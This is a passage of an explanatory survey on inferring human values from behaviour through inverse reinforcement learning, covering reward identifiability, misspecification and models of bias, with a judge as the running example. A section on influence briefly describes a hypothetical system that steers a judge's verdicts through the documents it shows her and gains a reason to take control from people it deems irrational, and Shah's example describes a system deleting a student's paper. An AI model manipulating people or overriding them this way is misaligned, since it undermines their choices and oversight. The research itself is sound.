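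Whether this matters depends on what the learned reward is for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose that a kind of data is good enough for a purpose if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result for that purpose. They also work out which rewards cannot be distinguished using each kind of data, assuming unlimited data and rewards that may depend on the next state.

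| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfectly rational expert | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping, and redistribution among next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to steps that never come up |
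| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of history | Changes to impossible steps |

Redistribution means changing the rewards for an action's different results while keeping their average the same. In the first court, the reward for ordering a report is −0.3 whatever happens. Suppose it were instead −1 when a useful report arrives and 2.5 when none does. The average would still be −0.3 (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × 2.5), so the judge would behave the same way. But in the second court, the average would rise to 2.15. The learner would expect her to order reports constantly, because the reward is high when no useful report arrives.

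Skalse and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how wrong this can go. For any expected rewards we choose in the second environment, some reward that fits the expert's behaviour in the first will produce exactly those values wherever the transition probabilities differ. The result requires that the reward can vary with what happens next. If it can't, redistribution is impossible, but potential shaping can still cause the error in the table of the two courts.

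None of this matters if we only want the best policy for the first court, because all the rewards that fit a noisily rational judge have the same optimal policies there. Almost every kind of data that Skalse and colleagues studied is enough to find one. The exception is noiseless comparisons. These might show that the judge prefers an informed decision to deciding at once, and deciding at once to paying for a useless report. They would not show whether an 80% chance of the best result is worth a 20% chance of the worst.

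### Watching the same judge in two courts

A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the learner sees the judge order reports in 62% of cases in the first court and 45% in the second, and knows that her consistency is 1. Let c be her reward for ordering, and let d be her reward for deciding with a useful report, with deciding without one still worth 0. By the noisy choice rule, the logarithm of her odds of ordering equals the total value of ordering:

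c + 0.8d = 0.5 in the first court,  
c + 0.1d = −0.2 in the second.

Subtracting gives 0.7d = 0.7, so d = 1 and c = −0.3. The shaped reward no longer fits.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. In each environment, their formula gives the reward in terms of the unknown state values. Since the reward is the same in both environments, setting the two expressions equal eliminates it and leaves equations for the state values alone. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations in 200 unknowns. If the two environments are different enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant, which no behaviour could reveal.

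*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) defines "different enough" as a condition that a programmer can check. For n states, the table of coefficients in these equations must have rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. Fewer independent equations are enough if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features.

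Two judges in the same court can serve the same purpose if they share the same values but differ in patience. Suppose reports take a month, and a second judge counts next month's rewards at half their value. Ordering a report is worth −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 to her, so c + 0.4d = 0.1. Solving this together with the first judge's equation again gives d = 1 and c = −0.3.

But the learner has to know how patient each judge is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines learning without that knowledge. For every pair of discount factors that the researchers tried in a toy problem with two experts, they found a reward that fitted both experts. About 40% of those rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

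A deadline can also help, because the expert has less future to consider as it approaches. Cao and colleagues showed that one environment can be enough if the reward stays the same over time, the value of the final state is known, and the expert's actions have sufficiently varied effects. If a judge orders reports in January but stops as her June retirement approaches, the change reveals something about why she ordered them.

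Some parts of a reward cannot be identified from an expert's behaviour, however many environments she is observed in. Rolland and colleagues proved this for tasks with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the expert does, such as the weather or the stock market. A judge may be happier in years when crime is low, but if she cannot affect the crime rate, her rulings need not reveal this. The gap is harmless in any court where she still has no influence over crime, but it would matter if she became a minister who could affect it. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, under which a reward learned from several experts leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new environment even though it isn't fully identified.

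A perfectly rational judge reveals less in each court, but a learner that can choose the courts can still narrow down her values quickly. If she orders reports where 80% are useful but not where 10% are, then c must be negative and its size must lie between 10% and 80% of d. Testing her in a court where 45% are useful would halve that range, and eight halvings would narrow it to about 0.3 percentage points. A cost of 0.3 with a benefit of 1 would still lead to the same choices as a cost of 0.6 with a benefit of 2. Amin and Singh proved that if the learner may set the transition probabilities freely, it can remove all the experimental unidentifiability with a small number of environments that grows only logarithmically.

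### Fixing the answer by convention

Economists often have records from only one environment, so they add an assumption instead. Kang presents a classical result by Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who assumed that the researcher knows the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. If the researcher also knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise, the expert's choices determine all the other rewards. Researchers commonly set the anchor action's reward to zero. Hao and colleagues list other conventions, such as requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero.

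A convention produces a unique reward but not necessarily the right one. Suppose the researcher uses deciding as the anchor and sets its reward to zero with or without the report. The judge's behaviour in the first court then implies a reward of 0.5 for ordering, which is the shaped reward that gives the wrong prediction for the second court. Making the rewards in each state add up to zero leads to the same prediction. If the researcher instead knows from the court's accounts that ordering costs 0.3, the equation −0.3 + 0.8d = 0.5 gives the correct value, d = 1. So the assumption has to be true of the expert if the reward will be used under new conditions.

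Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares criterion to choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior. They first clone the expert's policy, then compute the reward from it, and prove how quickly the result approaches its target as the record of that behavior grows. They say explicitly that the target is one of the rewards that fit, and that choosing it does not remove the ambiguity.

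### How much data it takes

With a finite record, a learner can estimate d well only if the two environments differ widely. To estimate d with a standard error of 0.1, the learner would need about 1,700 decisions from each of the two courts. If the courts' rates of useful reports were instead 80% and 79%, it would need about 8.5 million from each. With unlimited data, either pair of courts would determine d exactly.

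*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme example. An expert prefers one of two states. Her actions have no effect on where she goes in one environment and almost none in another. The two environments pass Rolland and colleagues' test however small the effect is. But her behaviour is nearly random in both, so a reward with the opposite sign fits it almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where her actions matter a great deal, a policy trained on the reversed reward tends to leave the state she prefers.

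They therefore replace the pass-or-fail test with principal angles, a geometric measure of how much two environments differ. If the angles are large enough, a reward that nearly fits both experts will work reasonably well in any environment with the same states and actions. They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert can work in environments that differ only slightly from hers.

More recent work has improved the estimates of how much data is needed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the squared error in the reward weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The same rate applies to a measure of how well the learned reward explains the expert. Earlier guarantees of this kind shrank only as 1/√n, so ten times as many demonstrations cut the bound to about a third, whereas the new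 rate cuts it to about a tenth. The proof counts an error in the weights only as far as it affects the expert's behaviour in the environment where the learner watched her, so it doesn't protect against a shaped reward.

Using a learned reward in a new environment adds another source of error. The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward in the first environment, then compute the best policy for the second as if the estimate were exact. Hao and colleagues show that errors in the estimated reward then carry over directly into the policy. Their alternative solves both sets of equations together, which removes the largest part of one such error. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. But the method starts by fixing a convention, so it estimates whichever reward that convention selects.

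In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environments on a fixed list to watch the expert in. It first watches her in each one, then returns to those that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the reward. The loss from using the learned reward across the list falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, however long the list is. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

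Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's consistency is also known. If the assumed consistency is wrong, their guarantees still hold, but with an additional error that more demonstrations do not reduce. This error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour the model predicts.

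## Telling an expert's values from the expert's mistakes

The results for rational experts assume that the learner knows how the expert turns her values into choices, but nobody knows this about a real judge. She gets tired, forgets things and holds some false beliefs, so some of her verdicts don't serve her own values. A system meant to improve on her has to work out which verdicts those are.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Christiano reduces this difficulty to what he calls the easy goal inference problem. A system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is easy only compared with the real problem, where no observer has such a table. Christiano thinks it is still far from solved, and very hard even when the person is making fairly simple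 decisions in a toy world.

Greater accuracy, which improves most machine learning models, can't help here. The table already predicts the person perfectly, so a system that followed it would repeat all of the person's mistakes. To do better, the system must depart from the table where the person goes wrong, which requires a model of the person's errors. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair". He doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality is any easier than describing all of human behaviour.

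Suppose an appeals judge follows precedent when it conflicts with other considerations, unless the defendant is under 21. In 100 such cases, she makes 20 exceptions. These may be deliberate mercy, or they may be lapses she would want someone to prevent. Even a complete record of her conduct would be the same either way, but a system that serves her values should leave all 100 verdicts alone if the exceptions are mercy and change 20 of them if they are lapses.

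### Any values can fit any conduct

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the ambiguity goes far beyond two plausible readings. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what she values. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all her rationality and all her biases. A pair is compatible with her behavior if p(R) = π, where π is the policy she follows. They assume that the observer knows π and the environment perfectly, so the ambiguity doesn't come from a shortage of data.

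Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The expert's conduct therefore rules out no values, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce her policy.

Watching her in several courts could resolve most of the ambiguity if she were rational, but it might not help here, because an unknown planner may respond to each new court in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the theorem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption.

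They then single out three explanations that they call degenerate, because either the planner or the reward function does all the work:

- The indifferent planner produces her policy whatever she values, and her reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and her reward is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else.

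If a planner p and a reward function R explain her conduct π, then −p and −R explain it equally well. The planner −p treats every reward function as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The table applies all of these to the judge. The last row reverses the signs of the first.

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | What a system serving those values would do |
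|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses | Following precedent | Well, except when the defendant is under 21 | Follow precedent every time |
| Mercy | Precedent, and leniency for the young | Always well | Decide as she does |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Gives the same verdicts whatever she values | Anything, since no verdict is better than another |
| Greedy | Giving exactly the verdicts she gives | Always well | Decide as she does |
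| Anti-greedy | Avoiding exactly the verdicts she gives | Always as badly as possible | Give the opposite verdict every time |
| Sign-flipped | Breaking precedent | Badly, except when the defendant is under 21 | Break precedent every time |

Acting cautiously also can't protect a system that has only her conduct to learn from. A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy, measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 proof by Everitt and colleagues that every policy has at least half the maximum possible regret under some reward function.

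To see why, let R be the reward function with the biggest gap between the value of its best policy, V_max, and the value of its worst, V_min. If the person's reward function is R, a policy worth V under R loses V_max − V. If the person's reward function is −R, every value changes sign, so the same policy loses V − V_min. The two losses add up to V_max − V_min, so at least one is half the gap or more.

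Suppose the right verdict in a case scores 1 and the wrong one −1, and the system doesn't know which is which. Choosing the wrong one gives a regret of 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1, and no policy can guarantee less. But the theorem covers only the worst case, so a large loss may be unlikely even though the expert's conduct can't rule it out.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

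Most people would reject the degenerate explanations as contrived. Scientists often deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, which is its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program that contains any pair explaining her conduct can produce her policy with one more short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
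2. A program that contains her policy can build each degenerate pair with a few more short instructions. For the greedy pair, these are to score a verdict 1 if it matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and to pick the highest score.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore about as simple as any explanation of her conduct can be.

The sign-flipped pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the pair it came from.

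Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the judge's true values and biases, and every other pair of values and biases takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by proving both results only for "reasonable" languages, in which the constructions above never add more than some small number of characters. But how small that number must be is a matter of judgment, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

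A preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate explanations if the true one is much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, partly because human biases contain so much detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include such differences.

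They also argue that the policy doesn't contain all of this detail. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A particular division into values and mistakes therefore contains information about whoever made it. Nobody has found a simple procedure for making the division, though philosophers have studied rationality for thousands of years.

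If the conjecture is false, choosing the simplest explanation still doesn't identify her values. The true explanation would be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and any of them could be the shortest by a small margin.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than her policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity leaves the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent pair for some cases and the greedy pair for others, in whatever proportion makes the two complexities equal.

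### How people manage it

People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. The judge's colleagues, for example, would reject the idea that she hates every verdict she gives. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorems apply to people too, so people who agree must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The two researchers call these normative assumptions, because people cannot get them from observation alone.

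So the theorems show only that a system needs some starting assumptions to learn someone's values. A few weak assumptions rule out most of the explanations in the table. If we assume that the judge gets what she wants more often than not, the anti-greedy and sign-flipped explanations fail. If she wants something, the indifferent one fails. If her values are general considerations and not a list of verdicts, the greedy one fails. That leaves lapses and mercy, the only two explanations a colleague would have considered. To choose between them, we need to know whether leniency towards the young is a mistake, and none of these assumptions settles that.

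Another reply is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in the hand. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. Suppose we could read the program she follows. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and stays in if it is below 50%. She stays in either way, but the programs reveal different aims. We can use this method only if we are sure that the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and a judge's brain has no such labels.

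A commenter on Christiano's post suggested avoiding the question where the answer is unclear. The system would protect the person's ability to choose for herself rather than maximise an uncertain preference, even if that satisfies her preferences less well. For the judge, this might mean pointing out that the defendant's age seems to have affected her and leaving the verdict to her. The system then doesn't have to decide whether she is being merciful or making a mistake, but it also can't replace her.

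A system that influences the judge has a further problem, because the conduct it learns from includes her behavior under that influence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, people buy products because of manipulative advertising, and a naive system concludes that they love the products. A system that chose which documents the judge saw could steer her verdicts and then treat them as evidence of her values. If the system describes her as a planner and a reward function, it can at least represent the possibility that her values stayed the same and its influence made her serve them badly. But this description also gives the system a reason to take control from anyone it considers irrational, since it could serve that person's values better than they do.

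### Adding particular mistakes to the model

Since researchers can't avoid making some assumption, they have looked for better ones than the noisy choice rule. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides this work into efforts to add detail to the model of the expert by hand and efforts to learn the model from data.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds false beliefs and inconsistency over time by hand to its model of a person. The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, a person values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, she values them at about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait the extra day for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes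 her mind and takes the $100.

Some people foresee such changes of mind and others don't. In the researchers' example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation when she reaches the shop. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The researchers call Alice naive and Beth sophisticated. An observer who assumed that both were rational would have trouble explaining either route.

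The program considers many possible people, each with particular tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and randomness. For each one it calculates how likely that person would be to take the observed route, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person).

In one test, someone went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café, because she could have given in to temptation on the doughnut visits and planned around it on the café visit. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

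When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought the traveller preferred the café, which is close to an even split, though they call it a majority. Their other experiments give clearer support. In one, 120 people rated explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes, knowing that both had previously favoured the café. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation highest. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the traveller knew or liked. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three most likely according to the program.

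These experiments compare the program with human opinion, not with anyone's real preferences. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, agreement between the program and human opinion shows that the program has captured some of people's normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard as a priority for later work.

The same reasoning could apply to a judge who means to write her own opinions but adopts the winning side's draft whenever a deadline is near. Counting her choices suggests that she prefers the drafts, but a program that allowed for temptation might infer that she prefers to write her own.

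### Inferring beliefs and values together

False beliefs can distort the inferred values even if the expert reasons well. In the earlier example, the judge assigns a utility of −0.3 to ordering a medical report and 1 to deciding with a useful report. In her first court, 80% of reports were useful. She moves to a court where only 10% are useful, but nobody tells her, so she still orders them in 62% of cases.

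Suppose an observer knows the cost and the true 10% rate, and assumes that the judge knows the rate too. Her behaviour implies that ordering is worth 0.5 to her, so the observer solves −0.3 + 0.1d = 0.5 and concludes that an informed decision is worth d = 8, eight times its true value to her. A system that acted on this estimate would order reports whenever more than about 4% of them were useful, although by her real values they are worth ordering only above 30%.

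An observer who doesn't know what the judge believes can try to infer her belief along with her values. If q is the share of reports she believes to be useful and d is the value she places on an informed decision, her behaviour gives −0.3 + qd = 0.5, or qd = 0.8. She may believe that 80% are useful and value an informed decision at 1, or believe 40% and value it at 2, or believe 10% and value it at 8. More verdicts of the same kind would never separate q from d, so the observer needs other evidence about one of them, such as statistics the judge is known to have read.

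Economists who estimate preferences from choices face the same problem. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust say this work aims to recover a person's beliefs about the results of her actions, along with her rewards and discount factor. As a shortcut, economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. For the judge, that assumption would produce the wrong answer of 8.

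Rawat and Rust also note that both economics and inverse reinforcement learning still mostly assume rational choice. Besides hidden gains and losses, they describe another rational explanation for apparent mistakes, from Matějka and McKay (2015). If information takes effort to acquire, someone who gathers only as much as is worth the effort can choose exactly as the noisy choice rule predicts. A judge with 40 minor cases in a morning may get a few wrong because she has sensibly decided not to read every page. The result covers a single decision, not a sequence in which she would also learn as she went.

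Armstrong and Mindermann consider a broader version of this idea, in which many biases are good uses of limited thinking power in the environments where humans evolved. This could give a principled model of human planning, but they think it would be extremely difficult to work out. They also reject its assumption that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

### Good predictions and wrong values

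Steinhardt and Evans, in another post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe how a model can predict someone's actions well and still be wrong about her values. This can happen when an observer wrongly thinks she could have taken some action and concludes that she disliked it. For example, an observer who didn't know that French family judges must keep to the parties' requests might think a judge opposed shared custody when in fact neither parent had asked for it.

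An observer can also misjudge what someone values by misjudging what she knew. If she walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted a walk. Similarly, if she often forgets her password, an observer who assumes she remembers it will conclude that she enjoys resetting it.

A third cause is a wrong model of how she plans. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. They compared two models of her. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting this model gave a probability close to 1 that she didn't care about it. When she finally did the task, the model treated her whole record as noise, and its estimate of whether she cared returned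 to about where it had started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

Long-term plans make the problem worse. Suppose a judge reads dull filings for 99 days so that she can give a sound ruling on day 100. A model based on her loving to read filings predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model based on her real aim could predict all 100, but if it wrongly predicts that she will take two days off, it gets only 98 right. A programmer who chose the more accurate model would then pick the one that is wrong about her values.

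Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that finer details would expose the wrong model. For instance, a judge who wants to rule well returns to the passages that matter, unlike one who reads for pleasure. They think the objection is reasonable but that finer details aren't guaranteed to expose the wrong model, and they cite language models as an example. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, but the most successful language models Steinhardt and Evans knew of treated text as little more than a sequence of words. Models built around the trees predicted text less well, even though the linguists' theory seemed closer to how language works.

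### Learning the mistakes from data

A programmer could try to learn the planner itself instead of choosing a bias in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the appeal with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. He probably underestimated the work. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude instead that he enjoys writing at night, and might then delete the paper so that he could enjoy writing it again.

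Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to make some assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, which lets a system learn one planner from many tasks. This alone doesn't rule out that someone who seems to plan perfectly actually has the opposite goals and plans perfectly badly. So they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the system is given her goals for some of the tasks.

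They represented the planner by a neural network that takes a description of a task and a reward function and produces a policy. When the system knows the rewards for some tasks, it learns in two stages:

1. Adjust the network until it turns the known rewards into the person's observed behaviour.
2. Keep the network fixed, and for each remaining task adjust the reward until the network produces the behaviour observed there.

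When none of the rewards are known, the system learns them together with the network, while a penalty keeps the network's planning close to rational.

Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people with known biases who moved around a grid. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less precisely than an exact algorithm, and this imprecision hurt the estimates far more than learning the bias helped them. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need a mixture of learning and existing knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

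The method would also be hard to apply to a judge because it relies on the assumption that she plans in the same way across tasks. That is plausible for two burglary appeals, but less so for a burglary appeal and a custody dispute. Shah and colleagues note that people may use different shortcuts in different fields.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a judge will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values. Researchers have reached seemingly opposed conclusions about this.

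Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are fairly optimistic about inferring a person's reward with an imperfect model of that person. They first proved that, for any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. However, this person has to deviate from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

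They then proved that such failures can't occur, on average, under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch to another. If θ is the list of numbers that define the true reward and θ̃ is the inferred list, then

E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

D measures how far the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the situations she reaches, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Because the left side is squared, reducing D to a quarter halves the bound on the typical error. They also showed that D is at most proportional to the person's error about how the world works, or to the error in her assumed discount factor.

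Testing this on real people is difficult because nobody knows their true rewards. Hong and colleagues therefore used the video game Lunar Lander, where the goal is to land on a pad and the true reward is the pad's known position. They recorded ten players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a clone on the players' combined records and treated it as the true human policy. They then mixed increasing amounts of the clone into a model of a nearly perfect player. As the model came closer to the clone, the estimate of the pad's position based on it steadily improved.

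This is encouraging, but the system had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved the model by adding the behaviour it was meant to explain. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single reward fits the data best, and they give a simple navigation task that violates log-concavity.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the distance between two lists of numbers. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for affirming are very close but lead to opposite verdicts, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but lead to the same one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broader analysis, makes the same objection.

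Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. Their measure is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are opposite. Almost all pairs of reward functions score close to 0.5, so an inferred reward that scores 0.5 against the true one is little better than a random one. They then ask which errors in the model of the expert can push the inferred reward that far from the true one, even with unlimited data.

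| Error in the model of the expert | Guarantee on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong consistency (β) | The ranking of policies is still correct |
| Discount factor wrong by any amount | None better than a distance of 0.5 |
| Transition probabilities wrong by any amount | None better than a distance of 0.5 |
| Choice probabilities wrong by any small amount, under the noisy choice rule | None better than the maximum distance of 1 |

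A wrong estimate of the expert's consistency is harmless because it multiplies the whole reward by a constant. A wrong discount factor can do harm because of potential shaping, which changes the rewards without changing the predicted choices, but only for a given discount factor. Suppose a judge can order a report that always arrives a month later, and the learner assumes that she values next month's rewards at 0.95 of this month's. Adding 95 to the reward for ordering and subtracting 100 from the reward for every decision made with the report changes none of the learner's predictions, because 0.95 × 100 = 95. If her real factor is 0.96, the same changes make ordering worth 1 less, which is enough to reverse any preference for ordering weaker than 1. A smaller error in the discount factor can have the same effect if the added and subtracted amounts are larger.

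Errors in transition probabilities do similar damage because reward can be redistributed among an action's possible results. The last row of the table concerns judges who are nearly indifferent. A judge who affirms 50.1% of appeals and one who affirms 49.9% behave almost identically but prefer opposite verdicts, so a tiny error in the observed rate can reverse the inferred preference. Getting such a weak preference wrong would usually do little harm. But Skalse and Abate proved that requiring rewards to be reasonably large doesn't remove the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that don't affect choices and still represent only a weak preference.

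The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues bound the average error for a reward with a fixed form, while Skalse and Abate consider the worst case when the reward can take any form. In the example of the judge who orders reports, if the observer knows that ordering costs 0.3 and that only informed decisions have value, then thinking she believes 79% of reports are useful when she believes 80% are changes the estimate of d from 1 to about 1.01. If the observer allows every reward function, rewards of 95 and −100 are possible with the same one-point error.

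Dismissing such rewards as absurd, as most people would, is itself a normative assumption. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the restriction must not exclude the true reward. A safe restriction is easier to find for a narrow task. Christiano accepts that simple error models have worked well enough for tasks like driving somewhere, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Deciding appeals seems closer to designing a city, because a judge may care about almost anything in a case.

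### When mistakes reveal more

Mistakes can also make an expert's values easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of imperfect planning, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control over random events. They used simulations because they couldn't assign biases to real people or check anyone's true reward. In 20 small random environments, a learner that knew the bias and its strength had to identify the simulated planner's reward from 64 possibilities. For seven of the eight kinds, the reward was easier to identify at some strength of the bias than when the planner was perfectly rational.

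A short-sighted expert's decisions can reveal more about her values than a rational expert's, because a rational person may act the same way whatever she values. Suppose a judge loses 0.3 units of value now by adjourning a hearing but can make a fairer ruling later, and we want to know whether she values the fairer ruling at 1 or 3. A patient judge adjourns in both cases, so we can't infer the value from her choice. A short-sighted judge who counts later benefits at a fifth of their value compares 0.3 with 0.2 or 0.6. She adjourns only if she values the fairer ruling at 3, so we can infer the value from one decision.

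Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated car merging into traffic. The driver has one of four possible rewards, and the planning horizon is how many steps ahead the driver looks. The second column converts their results into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the learner gave to the true reward. Guessing would give 25%. The last two columns come from a different learning algorithm.

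| Planning horizon | Probability given to the true reward | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (maximum 1) | Normalised return from acting on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who looked seven steps ahead all merged between the same two cars, whatever their reward. Those who looked three or five steps ahead merged there too unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake.

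The benefit depends on knowing about the bias. If an observer wrongly thinks the short-sighted judge is patient and sees her refuse to adjourn, he will conclude that a fairer ruling is worth less than 0.3 to her, when it is really worth 1. In the random environments, treating biased people as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess about their rewards.

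An approximately correct model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength usually gave much better results than assuming the mistakes were random. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did less harm than ignoring it. But this evidence comes from simulated people with one bias each, while a real judge may have several, including some that psychologists haven't discovered.

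Chan and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that a system can learn more about what they want. A judge could do this only in mock hearings, because in real ones the parties would suffer from her bad decisions.

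## Whether experts' stated reasons are their real reasons

Judges write their reasons down, so a system might not have to infer them from verdicts. The appeals judge who makes exceptions for defendants under 21 could say in her opinions that she does so, and why. Her verdicts would then be much less ambiguous, if what she wrote was accurate.

A judge's "reason" for a verdict can mean something that justifies it or something that caused her to reach it. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. For example, a judge may correctly write that precedent requires her to reverse a conviction that she would have reversed anyway out of pity, in which case her opinion justifies the verdict but doesn't explain why she reached it.

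A reader can check whether an expert's reasons justify a verdict by following the argument, but to find out what caused the verdict, researchers need to change one feature of the case, keep the rest the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

### One appeal, two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn did this with US federal judges at a seminar at Harvard Law School. Each judge had 50 minutes to read the file on a tablet, decide an appeal and summarise the reasons. The case was lightly altered from a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and training to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was committing war crimes, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The only question on appeal was whether that offence requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that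 the general's help was not so directed, so if the law required this, he had to go free.

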